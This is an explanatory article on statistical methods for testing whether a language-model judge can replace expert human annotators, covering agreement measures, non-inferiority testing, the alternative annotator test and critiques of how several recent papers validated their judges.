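# Testing whether a language-model judge can stand in for an expert annotator

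## What does a replacement test ask, and why do ordinary agreement figures not answer it?

Researchers and companies use large language models to grade text, such as by marking an answer right or wrong, rating a summary, or flagging a chatbot's reply as harmful. A model used this way is called a judge. Because judges are faster and cheaper than expert graders, an obvious plan is to have experts grade a small sample, compare the judge's labels with theirs, and leave the rest to the judge. A replacement test is a statistical procedure for making that comparison. It takes the labels that several experts and a judge gave to the same items and returns a yes or no on whether the judge may take a human grader's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found no standard way of making that decision, so they proposed one such procedure, the alt-test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

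Suppose three physicians, A, B and C, separately mark the same 100 answers to patients' questions as correct or incorrect, and a language-model judge marks them too. There is no answer key. The evaluator hired the physicians to supply the gold labels, the ones that count as correct, but the physicians disagree on some of the answers.

The evaluator could give the judge any of three jobs. The judge could replace C on the panel, so that A, B and the judge mark all future answers and the majority vote (the label that more than half of the graders give) settles each one. Whenever A and B agree, they outvote the judge, so its mistakes on those answers have little effect. The judge could instead replace all three physicians, in which case each of its errors enters the results. Or A and B could go on grading everything and use the judge as a tie-breaker only when they disagree. If A and B agree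 on 88 of the 100 answers, the judge decides the other 12.

Evidence that a judge can do one of these jobs is not evidence that it can do the others. Agreement figures average over all 100 answers, most of which A and B found easy enough to agree on, but a tie-breaker is used only on the answers where they disagreed. If there are two possible labels, the judge agrees with exactly one physician on each disputed answer, so its average agreement with the pair on those answers is always 50%, whether it breaks ties well or picks at random.

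### The agreement figures

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. Suppose physician A and the judge marked the 100 answers as follows.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: incorrect | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 70 + 15 answers, a raw agreement of 0.85. Some of that would have come about without any skill. A marked 80% of the answers correct and the judge 75%. Two graders who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both choose "correct" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of answers and both choose "incorrect" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this chance agreement out. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

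$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.57$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance alone. The correction for chance is large when one label dominates. If the two graders each marked 90 of 100 answers correct and agreed on 86 of the 100, kappa would be only 0.22.

Kappa compares two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, along with items that some graders skipped, and it works from disagreement:

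$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ, and $D_e$ is the share expected to differ among pairs drawn at random from the pool of all labels. In the table $D_o$ is 0.15. The pool holds 155 "correct" and 45 "incorrect" labels, so $D_e$ is 2 × 155 × 45 / (200 × 199), or 0.35, and alpha is again 0.57. Both measures have weighted versions for graded scales, in which large disagreements count more than small ones.

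None of these formulas includes a passing score. Calderon and colleagues ask whether 0.6 is sufficient on another common measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The answer depends on how well the human graders do. In the datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected, crowd workers agreed pairwise on 33% of items when they sorted pairs of associated words into 16 kinds of relation, and on 86% when they labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews. A judge with a raw agreement of 0.6 would be far above the human level on the word pairs and far below it on the reviews. Landis and Koch's verbal scale, which calls a kappa above 0.60 "substantial" and one above 0.80 "almost perfect", has the same defect because its cut-offs don't change with how well the humans agree.

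Kappa and alpha measure how closely a group of graders agrees, but the evaluator wants to compare one candidate with the group. This comparison requires a score for the humans, computed in the same way as the judge's.

### Leaving one expert out

If each grader is scored by how often they match the majority vote of A, B and C, then C is scored partly against C's own vote. Where A and B split, C's label becomes the majority label, so C matches it automatically.

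The advantage is large. If every grader, including the judge, is right on 80% of the answers and their errors are independent, A and B will split on about 32 answers in 100. C matches the majority on all 32, while the judge matches it on about 22. Over the whole set, C matches the majority on 84% of answers and the judge does so on 74%, even though the two are equally accurate.

A leave-one-annotator-out comparison removes this advantage. The evaluator holds out C and scores both C and the judge only by their agreement with A and B. In the example, C and the judge now each agree with A on 68% of the answers and with B on 68%, as two equally good graders should. The evaluator then repeats the comparison with A held out, and again with B held out, so the judge is compared with each expert. The alt-test uses this design, and Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three human graders.

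### What a test can establish

Even with fair scores, a gap between the judge and C on 100 answers may be due to which answers happened to be sampled. To account for this, a statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the tester rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

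The choice of null hypothesis matters a great deal. Let $d$ be the judge's shortfall, which is the held-out expert's agreement with the remaining experts minus the judge's agreement with them. Let δ be the margin, the largest shortfall the tester will accept.

| What the tester wants to show | Null hypothesis to reject |
|---|---|
| Superiority: the judge is better than the expert | $d \ge 0$ |
| Non-inferiority: the judge is not worse by more than the margin | $d \ge \delta$ |
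| Equivalence: the judge differs by less than the margin in either direction | $d \le -\delta$ or $d \ge \delta$ |

The test that most researchers know has another null hypothesis, $d = 0$. Rejecting it shows that the two graders differ, but failing to reject it shows very little, because the graders may be alike or the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

An example with A's labels as the reference shows how the choice of margin matters. B agrees with A on 88 of the 100 answers and the judge, as in the table above, on 85. Suppose that B alone matches A on ten answers and the judge alone on seven. The judge's shortfall is three percentage points, and its 90% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −4 to just under 10. A test of $d = 0$ gives a p-value of 0.63, so it does not detect a difference. With a margin of ten points the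 judge is only just non-inferior and equivalent, and with a margin of five points it is neither. A tester who sets the margin after seeing the data therefore in effect picks the result.

A replacement test should normally be a non-inferiority test, because an evaluator has no reason to reject a judge for being better than the physician it replaces. The alt-test is a non-inferiority test whose null hypothesis includes the margin.

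### Three arguments without a replacement test

Many papers that rely on a judge skip all this and argue directly from agreement figures. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattery or failing to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply violates a given requirement. To check the judge, six annotators from the authors' research group worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled its own 30 replies. The two annotators in a pair agreed on 88.9% of replies, with a pooled kappa of 0.76. The judge agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. The paper concludes that the judge is "approximately as consistent" with the annotators as they are with each other.

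The comparison is fair because it measures both the judge and each annotator against the labels of a single other person. A shortfall of 0.05 may well be acceptable, but nobody had set a margin in advance that would accept 0.05 and reject 0.10.

The paper also doesn't report how uncertain the two kappas are. By the usual large-sample approximation, a kappa of 0.76 on 90 items has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, so the human–human figure used as the benchmark is itself imprecise. The judge–human figure rests on the same 90 replies, each counted twice. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranges from 0.43 to 0.86, and is lowest with A2. A2 and a partner, A1, agreed on 26 of their 30 replies, while the judge agreed with A1 on 27 and with A2 on 23. The judge therefore looks like a good substitute for A2, whose place it would take alongside A1, but a doubtful one for A1. Across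 all six annotators, the judge does better than the human partner twice, the same once and worse three times, but the gap never exceeds three replies, and samples of 30 are too small to settle much either way.

A second study in the same paper produced different figures. It covered 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine requirements, and two annotators again labelled each reply. Human–human kappa was 0.73 and judge–human kappa was 0.65, so the gap had grown from 0.05 to 0.08. The gap also varied by requirement. On emotional expression, the judge agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other (92.5% against 85%). On flattery, the annotators agreed with each other on 90% of replies, but the judge agreed with them on only 70%. The pooled kappa therefore gives little assurance to an evaluator who wants to measure flattery.

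Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose their sample more carefully in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. Their benchmark requires models to find formulas that describe scientific data, and judges supply three of its scores: whether a formula meets a checklist of scientific requirements (validity), how much of a hidden equation it recovers (structure), and whether a formula written without any data matches the published one (memorisation). Five experts relabelled 135 submissions for each score without knowing the judge's label or which model had written the formula. The sample was spread evenly over the judge's output levels so that no single label dominated, and the paper gives confidence intervals. They argue that each judge's kappa lies within the range of the ten kappas between pairs of experts.

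| Score | Judge with the experts' majority | Average expert pair | Lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

Falling within the range of agreement between experts is a weak test, because the judge only has to match the two experts who agree least. Adding experts makes the test easier to pass. Three experts form three pairs and five form ten, and the lowest of ten values will usually be below the lowest of three. On validity, the judge's agreement is at the bottom of the range, and its interval, from 0.77 to 0.87, extends well below the agreement between any two experts.

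The two columns of kappas also measure different things, because the judge is compared with the majority of five experts, while each human figure compares one expert with another. A majority of five is a steadier target than a single expert. If five experts are each right on 80% of items, with independent errors and two possible labels, any two of them agree on 68%. A judge that is right on only 70% of items would also agree with their majority on about 68%, and so would look as accurate as an expert. This bias favours the judge, the reverse of what happens when C's own vote counts towards the majority. Huang and colleagues also report the judges' kappas with individual experts, which are comparable with the human figures. These run from 0.66 to 0.88, but that one range covers all three scores, so a reader cannot compare it with the human figure for any one of them.

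A significance test does not help if it tests the wrong hypothesis. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that answer questions by searching a store of documents. Its judge, the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, marks each answer correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Three assessors with master's degrees checked 1,500 answers, 100 for each combination of three system set-ups and five question sets. For each of the 15 combinations, the authors used McNemar's test to compare the judge's labels with the assessors' majority. Fourteen of the 15 differences were not significant. All five were non-significant for one system, HippoRAG 2, and the authors write that the judge gives "statistically equivalent evaluations" to those of the human annotators for that system.

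McNemar's test uses only the items on which two graders disagree. It compares how often the judge marked an answer correct when the assessors marked it incorrect with how often the reverse happened. The null hypothesis is that both are equally likely, so the test checks whether the judge and the assessors mark the same share of answers correct. It doesn't measure how often they disagree. A judge that differed from the assessors on 50 answers out of 100, with 25 in each direction, would get the highest possible p-value, 1.0, while agreeing with them no more often than would be expected from coin flips.

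The paper's results contain a mild case of this, in which the combination with higher agreement failed the test. On one question set, the judge and the assessors agreed on 91% of HippoRAG 2's answers. They disagreed about nine, six one way and three the other, and the combination passed with a p-value of 0.51. On another question set, they agreed on 94% of the answers from the paper's own system, PAI-2, but the six disagreements were all in the same direction, and the combination failed with a p-value of 0.031.

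The other problem is the small number of disagreements. With five or fewer, the exact form of McNemar's test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, because even five disagreements in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625. Ten of the 15 combinations had five or fewer disagreements, so a non-significant result was certain for those ten.

Pooling the counts reveals the difference that the separate tests missed. For PAI-2 without its question-preprocessing step, the judge and the assessors disagreed on 21 of 500 answers, and the judge was stricter on 19 of those 21. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in about two of every ten thousand samples. Menschikov and colleagues note that the judge scores two to three points lower than the assessors on average, which they call a slight conservative bias.

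That bias may be harmless. For the same 500 answers, the 90% interval for the judge's shortfall in the share marked correct runs from 1.9 to 4.9 points, so a claim of equivalence within five points would have held if that margin had been set beforehand. Such a claim would cover average scores, which are what a comparison of systems needs, but it would not justify replacing a person with the judge to grade individual answers. For individual answers, some of the evidence is less favorable. On HippoRAG 2's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the assessors' alpha was 0.93, while the judge's kappa with their majority was 0.73. McNemar's test found no significant difference for that combination (p = 0.29).

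## How does the alternative annotator test decide?

The alt-test needs labels from the judge and several experts, a record of which expert gave which label, and a margin that the evaluator chooses. Experts may skip items, because the test compares the judge with each expert only on the items that expert labelled. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the experts.

### From labels to wins, draws and losses

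With physician C held out, the evaluator gives both the judge and C an alignment score on each answer, which measures how well their label fits those of A and B. When the labels are categories, the score is accuracy, the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label. Write $f(x_i)$ for the judge's label on item $x_i$, $h_k(x_i)$ for expert $k$'s label, and $R$ for the experts other than $j$ who labelled the item. The judge's score with expert $j$ held out is

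$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

where the term in braces counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Putting $h_j$ in place of $f$ gives the held-out expert's own score, $S(h_j, x_i, j)$.

For numerical labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the score is the negative root mean squared error:

$$S(f, x_i, j) = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} \left(f(x_i) - h_k(x_i)\right)^2}$$

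The minus sign makes higher scores better. If A and B rate a summary 4 and 5, a judge that rates it 4 scores −0.71, while C, who rates it 3, scores −1.58. This comparison is harder when experts use different parts of the scale. One may use all five ratings and another only 2, 3 and 4. In the notes to their published code, Calderon, Reichart and Dror suggest rescaling each grader's ratings before the test when this happens. An evaluator who cares only about the order of the items can replace the ratings with ranks.

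When annotations are free text, the test needs a way to measure how similar two texts are, and the choice of measure can change the result. In one of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, crowd workers described abstract shapes in a few words. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers so that a program could measure how close two descriptions were. The pass mark is a winning rate of 0.5. Against the same human descriptions, Gemini-1.5-Flash passed with one embedding model (0.66) and failed with another (0.32).

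The next step turns each pair of scores into a win, a draw or a loss. Two indicators record the result:

$$W^f_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } S(f, x_i, j) \ge S(h_j, x_i, j), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$W^h_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } S(h_j, x_i, j) \ge S(f, x_i, j), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Both inequalities allow equality, so a draw sets both indicators to 1. The test uses the difference $d_{ij} = W^h_{ij} - W^f_{ij}$, which is −1 when the judge wins, 0 when there is a draw and +1 when the judge loses.

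This step ignores the size of the gap. If all three experts rate a summary 4, the judge loses to C whether it rates the summary 5 or 1, and both losses count equally. The margin therefore applies to the balance of wins and losses and doesn't limit how far the judge's ratings may be from the experts'. An evaluator who worries about rare but large errors needs another check.

### The test against the margin

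Averaging the indicators over the $n$ items that expert $j$ labelled gives two proportions. The first, $\rho^f_j$, is the advantage probability, the share of items on which the judge fits the remaining experts at least as well as the held-out expert does. The second, $\rho^h_j$, is the share on which the held-out expert fits them at least as well as the judge does. Draws count towards both, so the two can add up to more than 1. They cancel in the difference:

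$$\bar d_j = \rho^h_j - \rho^f_j = \text{share of losses} - \text{share of wins}$$

Calderon and colleagues write the margin as ε and describe it as a cost-benefit penalty on the human side, since a judge that costs much less than an expert may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The null hypothesis is that the judge's deficit is at least as large as the margin:

$$H_{0j}: \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_{1j}: \rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

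The test is a paired t-test, so called because it works on the difference between judge and expert on each item. It divides the distance between the average difference and the margin by the standard error, an estimate of how much that average would vary from sample to sample:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences. A strongly negative $t_j$ gives a small p-value, and the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. With fewer than 30 items the t-test may be unreliable, and Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that does not assume normality, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

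The alt-test's designers call a rejection a "win" for the judge over that expert and describe it as a statistically significant advantage once costs are taken into account. This wording is easy to misread, because with a positive margin a judge can "win" even when the expert beats it on more items than it beats the expert. All three designers also co-wrote *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which covers a later test for replacing annotators and uses the more accurate term "non-inferior".

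### Several experts and the winning rate

With three experts there are three tests, and each gives a bad judge another chance to pass by luck. The tests also overlap, because B's labels help determine how the judge compares with both A and C. An unusual run of labels from B can therefore affect both results.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, provided the correction that the alt-test uses. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th of them with

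$$\frac{i}{m} \times \frac{q}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

where $q$ is the highest false discovery rate that the evaluator will accept, normally 0.05. The evaluator finds the largest $i$ for which the p-value is no higher than its threshold, and rejects that hypothesis along with every hypothesis that has a smaller p-value. For three experts the sum in the denominator is 1.83 and the thresholds are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. A small p-value can miss its own threshold and still count. With p-values of 0.012, 0.017 and 0.30, for instance, the second is below 0.0182, so the evaluator rejects the first two hypotheses.

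The sum in the denominator makes the procedure work however the tests depend on each other. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved this, and also that an older procedure without the sum is enough when the tests are positively related in a specific sense. They call the version with the sum conservative. For ten experts the sum is 2.93, so the thresholds are about a third of what they would be without it.

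The winning rate is the share of experts for whom the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis after the correction:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{H_{0j} \text{ is rejected}\}$$

The judge passes if ω, the share of experts it wins against, is at least 0.5. With three experts, it has to win against two. Calderon and colleagues describe the threshold as winning against a majority, though with an even number of experts exactly half is enough. They allow a stricter cut-off where mistakes have serious consequences.

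With three experts, the correction limits how often a judge that should fail will pass, provided that the p-values are sound. If the judge is outside the margin for all three, Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem limits the chance of any rejection, and so of a pass, to 5%. If it is within the margin for one expert and outside it for two, it can pass only by wrongly winning against at least one of those two, so at least half of the rejections in any pass are mistaken. The theorem limits the expected share of mistaken rejections in this case to 0.05 × 2/3, or 0.033, so the chance of a pass is at most twice that, about 6.7%.

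An evaluator who tests a judge on several kinds of item needs to apply one correction across all the comparisons. Calderon and colleagues give the example of five subject areas with three annotators each. The evaluator applies the correction to all 15 p-values, computes a separate winning rate for each area, and reports the number of areas in which the judge passed.

### A worked example

We now add C's labels to the physicians' 100 answers, on which A and B agree 88 times and the judge agrees with A 85 times. Only the pattern of agreement affects the scores, so three experts and two labels give eight combinations to consider.

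| Physicians | Judge | Answers | Judge against A | Judge against B | Judge against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Agrees with them | 74 | draw | draw | draw |
| All agree | Dissents | 8 | loss | loss | loss |
| A alone dissents | Sides with B and C | 2 | win | draw | draw |
| A alone dissents | Sides with A | 1 | draw | draw | draw |
| B alone dissents | Sides with A and C | 6 | draw | win | draw |
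| B alone dissents | Sides with B | 3 | draw | draw | draw |
| C alone dissents | Sides with A and B | 4 | draw | draw | win |
| C alone dissents | Sides with C | 2 | draw | draw | draw |

On four answers, C alone dissents and the judge sides with A and B. When C is held out, the judge matches both remaining physicians and scores 1, while C matches neither and scores 0, so the judge wins. When A is held out, the remaining physicians, B and C, disagree. A and the judge each match one of them, so both score ½ and draw.

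Against B, the judge has 6 wins, 86 draws and 8 losses, and the average difference is (8 − 6)/100 = 0.02. The squared differences add up to 14, so

$$s_B = \sqrt{\frac{14 - 100 \times 0.02^2}{99}} = 0.376$$

and the standard error is 0.0376. With a margin of 0.1,

$$t_B = \frac{0.02 - 0.10}{0.0376} = -2.13$$

which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018. The same steps for A and C complete the table.

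| Held-out physician | Wins | Draws | Losses | $\rho^f_j$ | $\rho^h_j$ | $\bar d_j$ | $t_j$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.06 | −1.28 | 0.10 |
| B | 6 | 86 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 | −2.13 | 0.018 |
| C | 4 | 88 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −1.73 | 0.043 |

Two of the p-values are below 0.05, so without a correction the judge would have a winning rate of 0.67 and pass. With the correction, the sorted p-values of 0.018, 0.043 and 0.10 are all above their thresholds of 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273, so the winning rate is 0 and the judge fails.

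If the evaluator had set the margin at 0.2, the value that Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts, all three p-values would have been below 0.0001 and the winning rate would have been 1. The judge would have counted as beating every physician, even though it lost to each of them on more answers than it won.

In this example, the average difference $\bar d_C$ is also the gap between C's and the judge's average agreement with A and B. C agrees with A on 91 answers and with B on 85, an average of 88. The judge agrees with A on 85 and with B on 83, an average of 84, so the gap is 0.04. When three experts label every item and there are only two possible labels, the balance of wins and losses always equals the judge's shortfall in average agreement. This is because everyone scores either 0 or 1 when the two remaining experts agree, and ½ when they disagree. With more experts or more labels,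 the two quantities can differ. Suppose four remaining experts give the labels X, X, Y and Z. A held-out expert who chose X scores ½ and a judge that chose Y scores ¼. The shortfall is ¼, but the test counts it as a full loss.

### Ranking judges by advantage probability

The winning rate is a poor way to choose between judges. With three experts it has only four possible values. It depends on the margin, and it ignores how clearly the judge won: Calderon and colleagues point out that advantage probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 add the same amount to the winning rate if both lead to a rejection. It also tends to rise with the number of items, because a larger sample makes rejections easier. To compare judges they recommend the average advantage probability,

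$$\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \rho^f_j$$

which involves neither a margin nor a significance test. More items make it more precise without pushing it up or down on average. It also has the same reading for categories, ratings and free text: the probability that the judge's label is as good as or better than that of a randomly chosen annotator, where "good" means close to the other annotators.

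For categories, using ρ instead of accuracy seldom changes which judge scores higher. Calderon and colleagues ranked models by ρ and by accuracy against the majority vote, and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.92 between the rankings (1 would mean identical order). For ratings and free text the average was 0.84, excluding one dataset with heavily skewed ratings, where the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions. The case for ρ therefore depends more on how it can be interpreted than on whether it picks different judges.

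Some studies report the advantage probability, ρ, because they cannot use the winning rate. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each, so the separate tests had too little power for the winning rate to be informative. With the correction, a judge would need p-values of about 0.008 or less in at least 144 comparisons to pass. The paper relies on ρ instead, which is a reasonable summary but does not establish whether the judge can replace the annotators, because a high ρ alone is not enough to pass the test.

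Draws also make ρ look better than it should. In the worked example ρ is 0.92, but the judge beat each physician on only two to six answers out of 100, and most of the 0.92 comes from answers on which everyone agreed. The physicians' own figures, the $\rho^h_j$, are all higher, at 0.94 to 0.98. An advantage probability is hard to interpret without the human figure for comparison, and both are hard to interpret without the share of draws.

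### The judge that scores 1

Calderon and colleagues prove that when the score is accuracy, a judge that always predicts the majority vote of all the experts reaches the highest possible advantage probability, ρ = 1. When the score is negative root mean squared error, a judge that always predicts the experts' mean does too. Real judges don't have access to the experts' labels, so the theorem describes the ideal judge under this measure.

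For categorical labels, the proof compares the judge with one expert at a time. If the held-out expert chose the majority label, the judge gave the same label and the two draw. If the expert chose a different label, the majority label had at least as many votes in the full panel as the expert's label. Holding out the expert removes one vote from the expert's label and none from the majority label, so the majority label now has more votes and the judge wins. This holds even if two labels tie for the most votes and the judge picks one of them at random. The judge never loses, so its advantage probability is 1 against every expert.

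For ratings, the proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them. Suppose the experts' ratings are 2, 4 and 5, so the judge predicts their mean, 3.67. If we hold out the expert who gave 4, the judge's squared distances to 2 and 5 add up to 4.56 and the expert's add up to 5, so the judge wins. The judge always wins or draws because its total over the whole panel is no higher than any expert's. Dropping the held-out expert's rating can only reduce the judge's total, and it doesn't change the expert's total because the expert's distance to their own rating is zero.

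The best possible judge by this measure is therefore one that reproduces the consensus of the particular experts on the panel. If they all make the same mistake on an item, this judge repeats it, and a judge that labels the item correctly loses to every expert. Such items may be rare. If three experts are each right on 80% of items, with two labels and independent errors, all three are wrong on 0.8% of items, and a perfect judge still has an advantage probability of 0.992. Experts who trained together or follow the same flawed guideline will be wrong together more often than that.

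### Disputed items with two labels

The theorem shows that following the majority is enough to reach ρ = 1, but not that it is necessary. With a panel of three and two labels, a judge can reach ρ = 1 without following the majority. This result is derived below from the formulas and is not a published finding.

With three experts and two labels, an item is either unanimous or split 2–1. If it is split and the held-out expert is the dissenter, the remaining two agree with each other, so the held-out expert scores 0 and the judge cannot score less. If the held-out expert is in the majority, the remaining two disagree, so any label matches exactly one of them and the judge and the held-out expert both score ½. The judge therefore wins or draws on every split item, whichever label it chooses. It loses only when it dissents from a unanimous panel (the second row of the table of eight combinations),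 and then it loses to all three experts.

The average difference therefore reduces to two probabilities:

$$\bar d_j = P(\text{experts unanimous, judge dissents}) - P(j \text{ alone dissents, judge sides with the other two})$$

The advantage probability depends on only one of them:

$$\rho^f_j = 1 - P(\text{experts unanimous, judge dissents})$$

In the worked example it is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for all three physicians, and it would be 0.92 however the judge had handled the disputed answers.

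The judge originally sided with the majority on 12 of the 18 disputed answers. If it sided with the lone dissenter on all 18 instead, it would have no wins, 92 draws and 8 losses against each physician, and an average difference of 0.08. With a margin of 0.2, $t$ would be −4.40 in all three comparisons and every p-value would be below 0.0001, so the judge would still pass with a winning rate of 1. If it also agreed with the physicians on the eight unanimous answers where it dissents, it would reach the theorem's maximum of ρ = 1 while contradicting the majority on every disputed answer.

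Siding with the majority does help the judge by earning it wins. The judge would need those wins to pass with a margin of zero, but it can pass without them when the margin is positive. The evaluator in the opening example who wants a tie-breaker for A and B should be wary of such a pass, because the judge can earn it entirely on answers that needed no tie-breaker.

The result is a special case of a rule for panels of any size and any number of labels. The judge loses to expert $j$ only if $j$'s label has at least two more votes in the full panel than the judge's label. On a 2–1 split with two labels, the lead is only one vote. Some consequences are easy to check:

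- With three experts and three or more labels, the judge can lose on a 2–1 split, but only by choosing a label that no expert gave.
- With four experts and two labels, a judge that sides with the dissenter on a 3–1 split loses to each of the other three.
- With five experts and two labels, it can lose on a 4–1 split but not on a 3–2 split.
- With two experts and two labels, every disagreement gives the judge a win against one expert and a draw with the other.

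A larger panel therefore penalises a judge for dissenting from a clear majority but still costs it nothing on the closest splits.

The rule assumes that every expert's vote counts equally. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version in which the evaluator gives each expert a quality weight, which enters both the alignment score and the winning rate. Suppose A has twice the weight of B and twice the weight of C. A and B give the same answer, while C and the judge give a different one. With B held out, B matches A and scores ⅔, while the judge matches only C and scores ⅓, so the judge loses to B on a disputed item. Weighting can therefore remove the exemption for some disputed items, but only if the evaluator has good grounds for ranking the experts.

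### Testing whether a model outperforms people

Sometimes the evaluator has gold labels, such as the answer key to an exam, and wants to know whether a model does better than people. Calderon and colleagues adapt the alt-test to this question with two changes. They compute the alignment score by comparing the model and each person with the gold label instead of with the other people's labels, and they set the margin to zero because the model is not being proposed as a replacement for anyone.

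When the labels are categories, the model wins an item if it is right and the person is wrong, loses if the reverse happens, and draws otherwise. The average difference is then the person's accuracy minus the model's, so the alt-test becomes a superiority test for each person, corrected for the number of people. The winning rate is the share of people whom the model significantly outperforms.

That share can lead to a different conclusion than a comparison of averages. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that scores 70 on an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20. The human average is 60, so the model appears to be ahead, but it beats only one of the three people, a winning rate of 0.33. Averages can also mislead when some people answer more questions than others, because those people have more influence on the human mean. As a real comparison of averages, Calderon and colleagues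 cite a study in which language models answered 85.0% of questions on a neurology board-style exam correctly, against a human mean of 73.8%. Readers can't tell from that mean how many of the people scored above 85%.

Gold labels also mean that the judge can lose on items where the annotators disagree. Suppose that A and B mark an answer correct, C marks it incorrect, and the gold label is "correct". A judge that agrees with C loses to both A and B, whereas the ordinary alt-test would have counted all three comparisons as draws.

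## What changes when the judge is placed inside the panel of graders?

The alt-test keeps the judge outside the panel and compares it with one held-out expert at a time. Other tests replace an expert with the judge and measure whether agreement within the panel falls. Before language models existed, statisticians who studied human raters had already extended kappa to compare one outside rater with a group.

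A simple version of the comparison uses only averages. In the running example, two physicians agree on 88 of the 100 answers on average, and the judge agrees with a physician on 84. If the judge replaces one physician, the panel has one pair of physicians and two pairs that include the judge. Over the three possible replacements, average agreement within the panel falls from 88 to (88 + 84 + 84)/3 = 85.3.

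The evaluator then has to decide whether a loss of 2.7 points is too much. Recent tests base the limit on the spread in the experts' own agreement, the gap between two groups of people, or a fraction of the experts' disagreement.

### A z-score from three experts

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers. Three experts had compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. To pass the first screen, a judge's scores had to correlate with the experts' average at 0.80 or higher, and 36 judges passed. Correlation alone is too weak a requirement, because a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly with the experts.

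The next step uses kappa. Let $\bar\kappa_f$ be the judge's average kappa with the three experts, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between pairs of experts. The judge's z-score is

$$z = \frac{\bar\kappa_f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1. They call a judge with a z-score above 1 "super-consistent", because it agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. Both kinds are in the top tier, so a judge that passes the screen misses that tier only if it agrees too little with the experts. Twenty-seven judges reached the top tier, 23 of them human-like and four super-consistent.

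The weakness of this rule is σ, which measures how much the pairs of experts differ from each other. The more they differ, the more easily a judge passes, as these invented panels illustrate.

| Kappas between experts (A–B, A–C, B–C) | μ | σ | Judge passes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.89 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.082 | 0.72 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.094 | 0.67 |

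In the last panel, A and B agree about as well as in the first, but C is careless. C's carelessness lowers the pass mark from 0.89 to 0.67 by reducing the mean and widening the spread. A judge with a kappa of 0.75 with each of A and B and 0.55 with C would pass, although it agrees with the two good experts far less than they agree with each other.

Three values are also too few to estimate a spread. If the kappas were independent draws from a normal distribution, σ would fall between 0.13 and 1.57 times its true value in 95% of panels. Real kappas aren't independent, because they share experts, so this range is only a rough guide. Adding items wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three people.

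Han and colleagues' cut-off of 1 is not comparable to the 1.96 used in significance testing, though they describe it as stricter. A significance test divides by a standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, whereas σ here measures differences between people and does not account for the sampling of items. The cut-off is also an odd standard for the experts themselves, because at least one pair of them falls outside the human-like range in every panel. This follows from the definition of σ, which makes the squared z-scores of the three expert pairs always add up to 3.

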